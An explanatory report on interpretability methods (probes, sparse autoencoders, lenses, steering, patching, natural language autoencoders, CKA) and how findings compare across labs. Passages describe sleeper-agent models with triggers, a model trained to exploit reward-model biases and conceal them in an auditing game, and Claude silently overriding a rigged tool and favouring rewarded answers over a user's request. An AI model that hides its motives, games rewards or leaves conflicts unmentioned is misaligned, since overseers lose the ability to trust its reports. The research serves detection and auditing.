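# Shared Internal Representations in Frontier Language Models: What Independent Research Groups Have Found

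## What a representation inside a language model is, and what agreement between labs can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known examples. Between input and output, the network computes millions of intermediate numbers, and engineers don't decide in advance what any of them should stand for. Any structure in these numbers arises during training, which adjusts billions of parameters to improve the network's predictions. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for this structure.

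Groups at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the start-up Goodfire and several universities have recently reported similar-sounding structures inside different models. These include circular codes for numbers, directions for emotions and character traits, words that stand for the steps of a calculation but don't appear in the output, and signs that a model has recognised a test. Several teams may have found the same thing, or they may have found different things and given them the same name. Their tools may also tend to produce such results whatever the model. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about what a model computes and what an experiment on it can establish.

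### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how they work using the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". His explanation appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of expert responses that Anthropic invited in 2026.

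The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then keeps a running list at each token position, called the residual stream. A course page from Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, credits the idea to an Anthropic post, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Each part reads the residual stream and adds its result to it, so if x is the stream before and F(x) is what the part computes, the stream afterwards is x + F(x). A late layer can therefore use what an early layer worked out only if the residual stream carries it in some form.

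At the position of "Jordan", the residual stream at first holds little more than the identity of that token. Attention adds the fact that the previous token was "Michael". The MLP parts of the following layers use both facts to look up what the model has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago. This lookup happens before any words in the sentence indicate that a sport is needed. Later layers retrieve the relevant part when the model has to continue after "of". In the last stage, the output step or unembedding, the model multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Here "basketball" gets a high score.

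An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position. In Qwen 3.6 27B, a mid-sized model with published parameters, each activation is 5,120 numbers long. Qwen's model card also lists 64 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 entries. Six tokens passing through all 64 layers therefore produce about two million residual-stream numbers.

### Concepts as directions

Each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simpler example, a model with only three numbers per activation. Suppose the average activation over many texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat" direction, and a researcher can measure how far any new activation extends along it. A classifier that uses this measurement to detect a chosen property is a simple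 kind of probe.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the general idea popular under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model stores features, meaning properties of the text such as "about cats" or "in French", as directions, and that an activation is their weighted sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here each a is the direction of one feature and each z is how strongly that feature is present. One reason to expect features to be stored as directions is that most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so a later layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. Nanda also expects a feature's direction to stay the same from one text to the next, because many parts of the network use a feature like "basketball" and a shared format means they don't each need a separate code for it. Programmers give a module a single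 interface for a similar reason. He expects exceptions where only one part of the network reads what another writes.

How much of this holds in real models depends on the version of the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions and puts Sunday next to Monday. The weak form has ample support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a formal theory that connects two practical senses of "linear representation", that a probe can measure a concept along a direction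 and that adding the direction changes the concept in the output. As Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the last layer, while many of the findings that people now compare across labs come from the middle layers.

The answer also depends on what the researcher looks for. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT that learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, and one could have concluded that the model did not store the board linearly. When the same kind of probe was trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did store the board linearly, but by player rather than by color, which the first experimenters had not thought to try. Two labs that disagree about a feature may likewise have defined it differently.

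Qwen's vocabulary has about 48 times as many entries as an activation has dimensions, and a model presumably needs more concepts than words. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. In the simplest experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a tiny network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important. When each was rarely active, it represented more than two by using overlapping directions, which caused interference, meaning that one active feature also produces a faint signal for others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if a layer is to hold m features, with at most k active at once, and a linear probe is to read each within a small error, the layer needs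 on the order of k² log m dimensions. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its dimensions, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. The result does not specify the constants, so it gives no feature count for any real model, and how much real models rely on superposition remains in dispute.

In the same proof, the direction that writes a feature into an activation need not be the direction that best reads it out. A probe can detect "cat" without interference from "happy" if it is at right angles to the direction that writes "happy", even when the directions that write "cat" and "happy" are close together. So if one lab finds a feature's direction by steering (adding the direction to activations) and another finds it with a probe, the two directions could look quite different and both be right.

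### Present, used, understood

Researchers often use a sentence such as "the model represents X" to make any of three claims. The weakest is that someone can read X from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so its output would change if the representation changed. The most demanding is that researchers know which parts of the network produce X and how later parts turn it into an answer.

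Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a task where the right method is known. The networks processed sequences of nested brackets, and probes could read from them how deep the nesting was, how far apart elements lay in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing depth and distance from the residual stream had almost no effect on performance, while cutting the attention link to the bracket that had to close next ruined it. The two interventions differ, since one erases part of the residual stream and the other blocks a route, but the near-zero effect of the erasure is enough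 to show that the networks barely relied on the depth and distance information there. Something similar happens when language models make mistakes. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

A probe's failure to find information in a layer is weak evidence that the information is absent. A calculation by Garg and colleagues implies that a layer can hold information that a nonlinear probe could recover but a linear one could not.

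To show that a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a representation that is merely present to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The company's researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Before Claude answered, their Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation inclines the model to say now or later, showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", Claude named rugby, so the representation was affecting the answer. But a model can use a representation for one task and not for another. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with a "French" one while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent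 Spanish when asked. The information that the text was Spanish must have reached the writing process by some other path.

Even a successful swap does not settle the third claim. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, but swapping the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern changes the answer to 6. This shows that the answer depends on the "spider" pattern, but not which parts of the network use that pattern to produce the number. Nanda distinguishes variable interpretability, which finds what a model stores, from algorithm interpretability, which finds how it computes, and he places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first category. His account of the Michael Jordan sentence comes closer to describing an algorithm because it gives the position at which each step happens, but "lookup" there describes what the MLP parts achieve without explaining how.

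### Four kinds of agreement

When a second group reports what a first group reported, it may have done one of four things.

1. Replication on the same model: a second team fits a new dictionary of features to a model that another team has already mapped, and checks whether the same features come out.
2. Replication on another model: Nanda took the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had developed on Claude, and reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.
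3. Convergence of different methods: Park, Choe and Veitch found a gender direction in Llama 2 7B from word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while Anthropic found a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features.
4. Mapping between models: a team fits a matrix that turns one model's activations into another's, then checks whether the first model's direction for "French" also works as one in the second.

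Repeating a result on the same model is the simplest check for coding errors and for settings that happened to produce it. This check matters because, according to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 different teams that mapped the same model were reporting different results. Applying the method to another model tests whether a structure is general, but if the method itself creates the structure, it will do so in the second model too.

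When labs use different methods, their results are less likely to share a flaw, but we can't be certain they found the same thing. Lee and colleagues cite the gender example as a warning. One team turned masculine nouns into feminine ones, the other looked at sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question, and both called the result gender. Lee and colleagues also stress that evidence for a linear feature in one model does not guarantee one in a model with different training data or a different architecture.

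The most literal form of agreement between two models is a mapping from one's representations to the other's. Such a mapping is needed because the same model can be written in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues explain that if you multiply a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, every coordinate changes but the model's outputs stay the same. Raw numbers from two models are therefore not comparable, and "the same representation" has to mean the same up to some permitted transformation. The choice of transformation is central to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), which describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, either all models with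 the same output distribution have a given linear property or none do. Claude and Qwen have different output distributions, so whether they share such a property has to be tested empirically.

### Who can look inside which model

All the experiments above require access to a model's activations, but companies that sell access to closed models normally give customers only the text output. Only Anthropic can read or edit the activations of Claude, only OpenAI those of the GPT models behind its commercial service, and only Google those of Gemini. Outside groups work on open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, DeepSeek, and Kimi from Moonshot AI. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models and record or alter every activation.

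Only the maker of a closed model, or someone the maker gives access to, can therefore replicate a claim about it on the same model. Outsiders can still test the method on open-weight models, as they have with the Jacobian lens. Anthropic published the lens's code, helped set up a public demonstration on open-weight models and invited outside comment. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, then presented a small example on an open model. Nanda, who has the resources of a competing lab, also used an open model, Qwen. He says he would like to replicate the method to audit Gemini, but outsiders could not repeat that test.

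Nanda's success on Qwen makes the claim about Claude more credible, because it shows that the lens finds such a structure in a model Anthropic did not build. It cannot confirm Anthropic's figures for Claude, such as the estimate that the patterns behind the lens account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Nanda accepts the main finding but doubts that all the finer details carry over from model to model. A failure on Qwen would have been harder to interpret. According to the model card, three of every four layers in Qwen replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which needs less computation. Anyone who got a negative result could have blamed the architecture, the model's size or their own settings, and could not have found out which was responsible without access to Claude.

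## Methods that read and test a model's internal representations

Experiments on both Claude and Qwen start from the model's activations. The methods for reading activations differ in what a researcher has to supply beforehand and in what they return, which may be a score, a list of features, a few words or a paragraph of English. Steering, ablation and patching test whether the model uses what these methods read.

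### Probes and difference-of-means vectors

To build a linear probe, a researcher takes texts with known labels, say French and English, runs them through the model and records one activation h from each. A fitting procedure then looks for weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b positive for French and negative for English. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) named these classifiers "probes" and placed one at every layer. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a poor solution. So if a linear probe fails on its own training texts, no other linear probe would do much better on them.

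A difference-of-means vector takes even less work. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose a model has only three numbers per activation, the French texts average (3, 2, 2) and the English texts average (1, 1, 0). The difference is

d = (3, 2, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 2)

The French average scores 3×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 12 along d, and the English average scores 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×2 = 3. The halfway point, 7.5, can serve as the threshold. A new text with the activation (1, 1.5, 0.5) scores 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, which is below the threshold, so the detector classes it as English.

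This recipe can work surprisingly well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023. The team built a detector from prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In these prompts the assistant answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and the team subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation to get a direction. Scores along this direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of outscoring a random untriggered one. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that the trigger changes the activations so much that the two groups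 are separated along many directions, so the result is weak evidence that this particular direction represents the model's own dangerousness.

Both methods also pick up whatever else separates the two sets of texts. If the French texts were mostly recipes and the English ones mostly news, d would point partly from news to recipes. A flexible probe can also learn the task on its own, using the activation for little more than identifying each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this. A control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Selectivity can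 also reveal differences that accuracy does not. One layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same tagging accuracy as a baseline of random representations, but much higher selectivity.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar control on small networks that processed nested brackets. Probes with real labels reached an accuracy of 1.000, while probes with shuffled labels stayed at about 0.242, the accuracy expected from position in the sequence alone. Such controls are most important for complex probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm the researcher chooses.

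The critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for, and no control removes this limit.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does away with the labels. Its input is a large collection of activations from one layer. An encoder turns each activation h into a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from the few entries that are not:

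z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The directions a₁ to aₘ form the dictionary, and each is a candidate feature. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ penalizes inaccuracy. The other term penalizes active entries of z, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Implementations usually fix the length of the dictionary directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries of z.

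Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this loss rewards features that a person can understand. For instance, an SAE can rebuild the French average from the example, (3, 2, 2), as the French direction (2, 1, 2) plus a direction (1, 1, 0) for what French and English texts have in common. It can also store (3, 2, 2) as one dictionary entry, which incurs a smaller penalty because only one entry is active. If the dictionary has room, training may well settle on this second option, and "French" then never appears as a feature of its own.

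The features have no labels after training, so a person or another model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. According to Šekrst and Geld, OpenAI researchers automated this in 2023 for single neurons of GPT-2, and other teams later applied the procedure to SAE features. These teams grade a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. A label can pass this test but fail on different data if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside the feature.

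An October 2023 article in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes two later variants. Transcoders learn a dictionary that maps a component's input to its output, which approximates the component's computation. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers or several models, so they can be used to compare models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that crosscoders with a sparsity penalty like the one above can list a feature as new in a fine-tuned model when it isn't.

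Every SAE result also depends on assumptions about the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists several assumptions that prominent SAE papers never formally stated, including that the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, and that it misses no important features. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as SAE researchers, several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features let the agents reliably change the model's behaviour.

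### The logit lens

The logit lens, which requires no training, applies the model's output step to an earlier layer instead of the last one. This lists the words the model would favour if it stopped there. *CBMAS* (2026) cites a 2020 post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist as the method's origin.

Suppose the output matrix of the three-number model contains (2, 0, 1) for the French word "le" and (0, 2, 0) for "the". The activation (1, 1.5, 0.5) gives "le" a score of 2.5 and "the" a score of 3, so the lens ranks "the" first.

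Applying the lens at every layer shows how a prediction develops, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) names as its main use. The lens relies on early layers storing information in the format that the output step reads. When they don't, it returns unrelated words even if the layer holds the information the researcher is looking for. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of an activation on present and later words. All three lenses describe an activation with single vocabulary entries, none of which can express a full statement such as "the writer is probably a nurse".

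### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αd. With α = 0.5, the English activation from the example becomes

(1, 1.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (2, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 1.5)

Its score along d rises from 4.5 to 9, crossing the threshold of 7.5. The output also changes, since "le" now gets 5.5 and "the" gets 4. With α = 1 the score would be 13.5, which is above the average for French text. The same problem occurs in large models, where a strong push can move an activation to a value that no text would produce, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

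Ablation removes a direction. The researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h − (h · d / ‖d‖²) d = (1, 1.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (2, 1, 2) = (0, 1, −0.5)

After ablation, every text scores 0 along d, so this direction no longer distinguishes the languages. If the model then does worse at a task, the lost information probably mattered for it. However, the drop could also come from the unusual value alone, because the English average scores 3 and ablation has pushed the activation beyond the English side.

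In patching, the researcher runs the model on a real text that has the property and copies part of the resulting activation into a run on a text that lacks it. Suppose a French text produces the activation (2.5, 2, 1), which scores 9 along d. Adding 0.5d to the English activation gives it the same score. The result is again (2, 2, 1.5), but this time the size of the change comes from the French text.

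Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment of this type as the best available standard. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered Austin. When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered Sacramento. If they had misread the feature, the swap should have failed. The features belonged to a transcoder that imitated Claude, which leaves some room for error, but Claude itself produced the changed answer.

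The toy model also shows how a model can represent a property without using it. If formal and informal texts differ along (1, 0, −2), a probe can separate them perfectly. But this direction has a dot product of 0 with the output vectors for both "le" and "the", so moving an activation any distance along it doesn't change either word's score.

A steering effect can mislead in the opposite way. The French and English averages both score 1 along (1, 0, −1), so the difference between the means has no component in that direction. Adding this direction to the English activation gives (2, 1.5, −0.5), which produces scores of 3.5 for "le" and 3 for "the". A researcher who found this direction by testing steering vectors would have switched the output from English to French, even though the direction does not distinguish French texts from English ones. Steering shows that later parts of the model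 respond to a change in the activation, but researchers need separate evidence that French text normally produces that change.

*Position* notes that patching a real network can activate a parallel circuit that was dormant in the ordinary run. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because a redundant copy or another route through the network may have preserved the behaviour. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test. If a new probe trained on what remains after the ablation can still identify the language, the information is still there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction. This risks removing parts of neighbouring concepts too.

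Researchers have stronger evidence that a model normally uses a direction if they derive the direction from ordinary text, keep their changes along it within the range that ordinary text produces, and find that equally large changes in a random direction have much less effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that even then, the result is shown only for the distribution of texts in the experiment.

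### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used English descriptions in place of the SAE's dictionary. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only these passages and has to produce numbers that match the original activation.

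Training minimises the squared distance between the original h and the reconstruction ĥ. The team reports its success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts toward better ones. In the NLAs for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Each description gets a higher reward when its reconstruction error is lower, and training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

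A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model produces nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be processing at the end of each. Training on these descriptions, a step called the warm start, brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had learned. The explanations are readable because of the warm start and the penalty, since the reconstruction objective alone would allow any gibberish that the reconstructor can decode.

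The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. On five tests with known answers, the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Chalnev independently arrived at almost the same design and, in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, described its outputs as often plausible but very lossy, and usually guesses about the surrounding text.

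#### The auditing game

Anthropic uses NLAs to examine models before release, including for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. To find out whether the explanations help an auditor discover something new, the team set up a game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it found the common cause of the odd behaviours.

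Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of games when they had NLAs. Without NLAs, they won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The comparison with SAEs is informative because the team trained both tools on generic text without the Oxford documents. The SAE had features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. NLA explanations contained that idea and sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters held knowledge of the study, and some of its output may have come from those parameters rather than from the activation.

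The result also depended on the set-up. Output from NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. NLAs raised the auditors' success rate when they could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the pretraining texts. The Oxford documents were in those texts, and auditors searching them did well without NLAs. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports using a rubric with an added clause that credited evidence from model internals. The team added the clause after finding that the earlier rubric undervalued such evidence, and checked the new rubric against 22 reports that two authors had graded by hand.

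#### Good reconstruction with invented details

Training rewards any description that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, even a false one. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. Similarly, "the man who looks like a pirate" may be enough to find someone at a party, even if he isn't a pirate.

NLA explanations contain invented details. For a text on Korean history, one explanation named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract individual claims from explanations and compare them with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring positions was more likely to be true. Deleting a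 true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect on reconstruction is a poor test of any single claim. The team also tested whether the explanations carried information between the two models in a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little.

The claims discussed so far are about the text, so anyone can check them. To test claims about the model's own processing, the team looked for other evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool ran. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, also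 supported this. In another case, the explanations led the researchers to suspect that faulty training examples were causing a model to answer English questions in other languages, and they found such examples in the data.

The team also used explanations to steer the model. A system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The team edited the explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector. The team took this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt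 containing the same statement. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice of number, but a representation of the instructions would produce the same result as a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this objection on one released NLA by using its reconstructor to measure which of two explanations came closer to the original activation. The verbalizer's explanation of an activation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat copies of itself with one claim replaced by a false one only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment also assumed that the verbalizer's explanation was true. Where the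 replaced claim was already false, the test compared two false claims. The results therefore support the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it accurately, but the exact percentage means little.

Another suspicion is that a verbalizer merely recovers the input text from the activation and comments on that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier verbalizers by reconstructing the input text and answering questions from the reconstruction. This method did as well as the verbalizer on half the tasks in one standard set. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found the same weakness in activation oracles, related models that answer questions about an activation. There is evidence against this suspicion for NLAs. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*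 (2026), three fine-tuned versions of the same model processed identical text, and the verbalizer gave three different readings, which the text alone can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for most of the fine-tuned models tested, an NLA could recover the word the model was hiding.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that Qwen3-8B could often judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language better from NLA explanations than from the text itself. All their measures improved over the first 100 training steps, but after that the explanations became less informative about historical period and methods for solving mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. The explanations became considerably more accurate when a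 language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones in a brief final phase of training, but they became vague when the same reward applied throughout. This is not a fully independent replication, since Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.

The computation required limits who can repeat such work. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, while a probe needs one multiplication and a sum.

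### What each method can establish

The table covers the experiments above and a few from the first part of the report's subject, such as those on the bracket networks and Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs besides activations | Who has used it, on which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A chosen property is readable | Labelled texts and a control task | *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*: ELMo; *Refit the Probe*: small transformers |
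| Difference of means | Two sets of texts differ along a direction | Two sets that differ in little else | MacDiarmid and colleagues: sleeper agents; Bazzani and Mossing: Qwen3-8B |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few recurring components can approximately rebuild each activation | A large sample of activations, then labelling | Anthropic: a one-layer transformer, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Logit lens | Which words a layer already favours | The model's output matrix | nostalgebraist, who introduced it |
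| Natural language autoencoder | Hypotheses in plain English, for other methods to test | Two further language models and reinforcement learning | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemma 3 27B; Bazzani and Mossing: Qwen3-8B |
| Steering | Later layers respond to a direction | A direction and a random one for comparison | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6; Bazzani and Mossing: Qwen3-8B |
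| Ablation | The model relies on what the researcher removed, if performance drops | A check for leftover information and side effects | *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*: small transformers |
| Patching | A value from another run is enough to change the output | Matched texts and a choice of layer and position | Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic: Claude Haiku 3.5, by swapping features |

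## Measuring whether two models represent things alike

Researchers can't compare raw activations from two models, because each model has its own coordinates. In the three-number toy model, French texts differed from English ones by (2, 1, 2), but a second model that started training from different random parameters might separate the two languages just as well along (0, 3, 0). *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls this lack of a natural correspondence between neurons a key challenge in analysing hidden representations. Models of different sizes also have activations of different lengths, so researchers can't subtract one model's activations from the other's.

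To measure whether two models represent things alike, a researcher can compare how the models arrange the same set of texts, fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, or pair up their features.

### Comparing how two models arrange the same texts

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common measure of arrangement. The researcher runs the same n texts through both models, subtracts each model's average activation, and collects the results in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. Then

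CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a more intuitive reading. For each model, write down the dot product of every pair of activations, which shows how similar the model makes each text to every other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of similarities, so it runs from 0 to 1.

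Suppose each activation is a single number, and three texts have activations of 1, 0 and −1 in one model (X) and 1, 1 and −2 in the other (Y). YᵀX is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 6, so CKA is 9 / (2 × 6) = 0.75. Uniform rescaling doesn't change CKA, so activations of 5, 0 and −5 in the second model would give a CKA of 1. Rotation doesn't change it either, so CKA works for models that use different coordinates. Its weakness is that large dot products dominate the sum, so two models can get a high CKA because they match along a few directions in which texts vary a lot, even if they differ along all the others.

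Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the similarities and asks only which texts are closest to which. For each text i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and counts how many appear in both sets:

overlap = average over all texts of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Take five sentences about a cat, a dog, a vet, a bank and a shop, and again let each activation be one number. Model A places them at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 8. Model B agrees except that it places the vet at 5, closer to the other businesses than to the animals. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

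| Sentence | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep | dog, vet | dog, vet | 2 of 2 |
| The dog is barking | cat, vet | cat, vet | 2 of 2 |
| The vet is open | dog, cat | bank, shop | 0 of 2 |
| The bank is open | shop, vet | shop, vet | 2 of 2 |
| The shop is closed | bank, vet | bank, vet | 2 of 2 |

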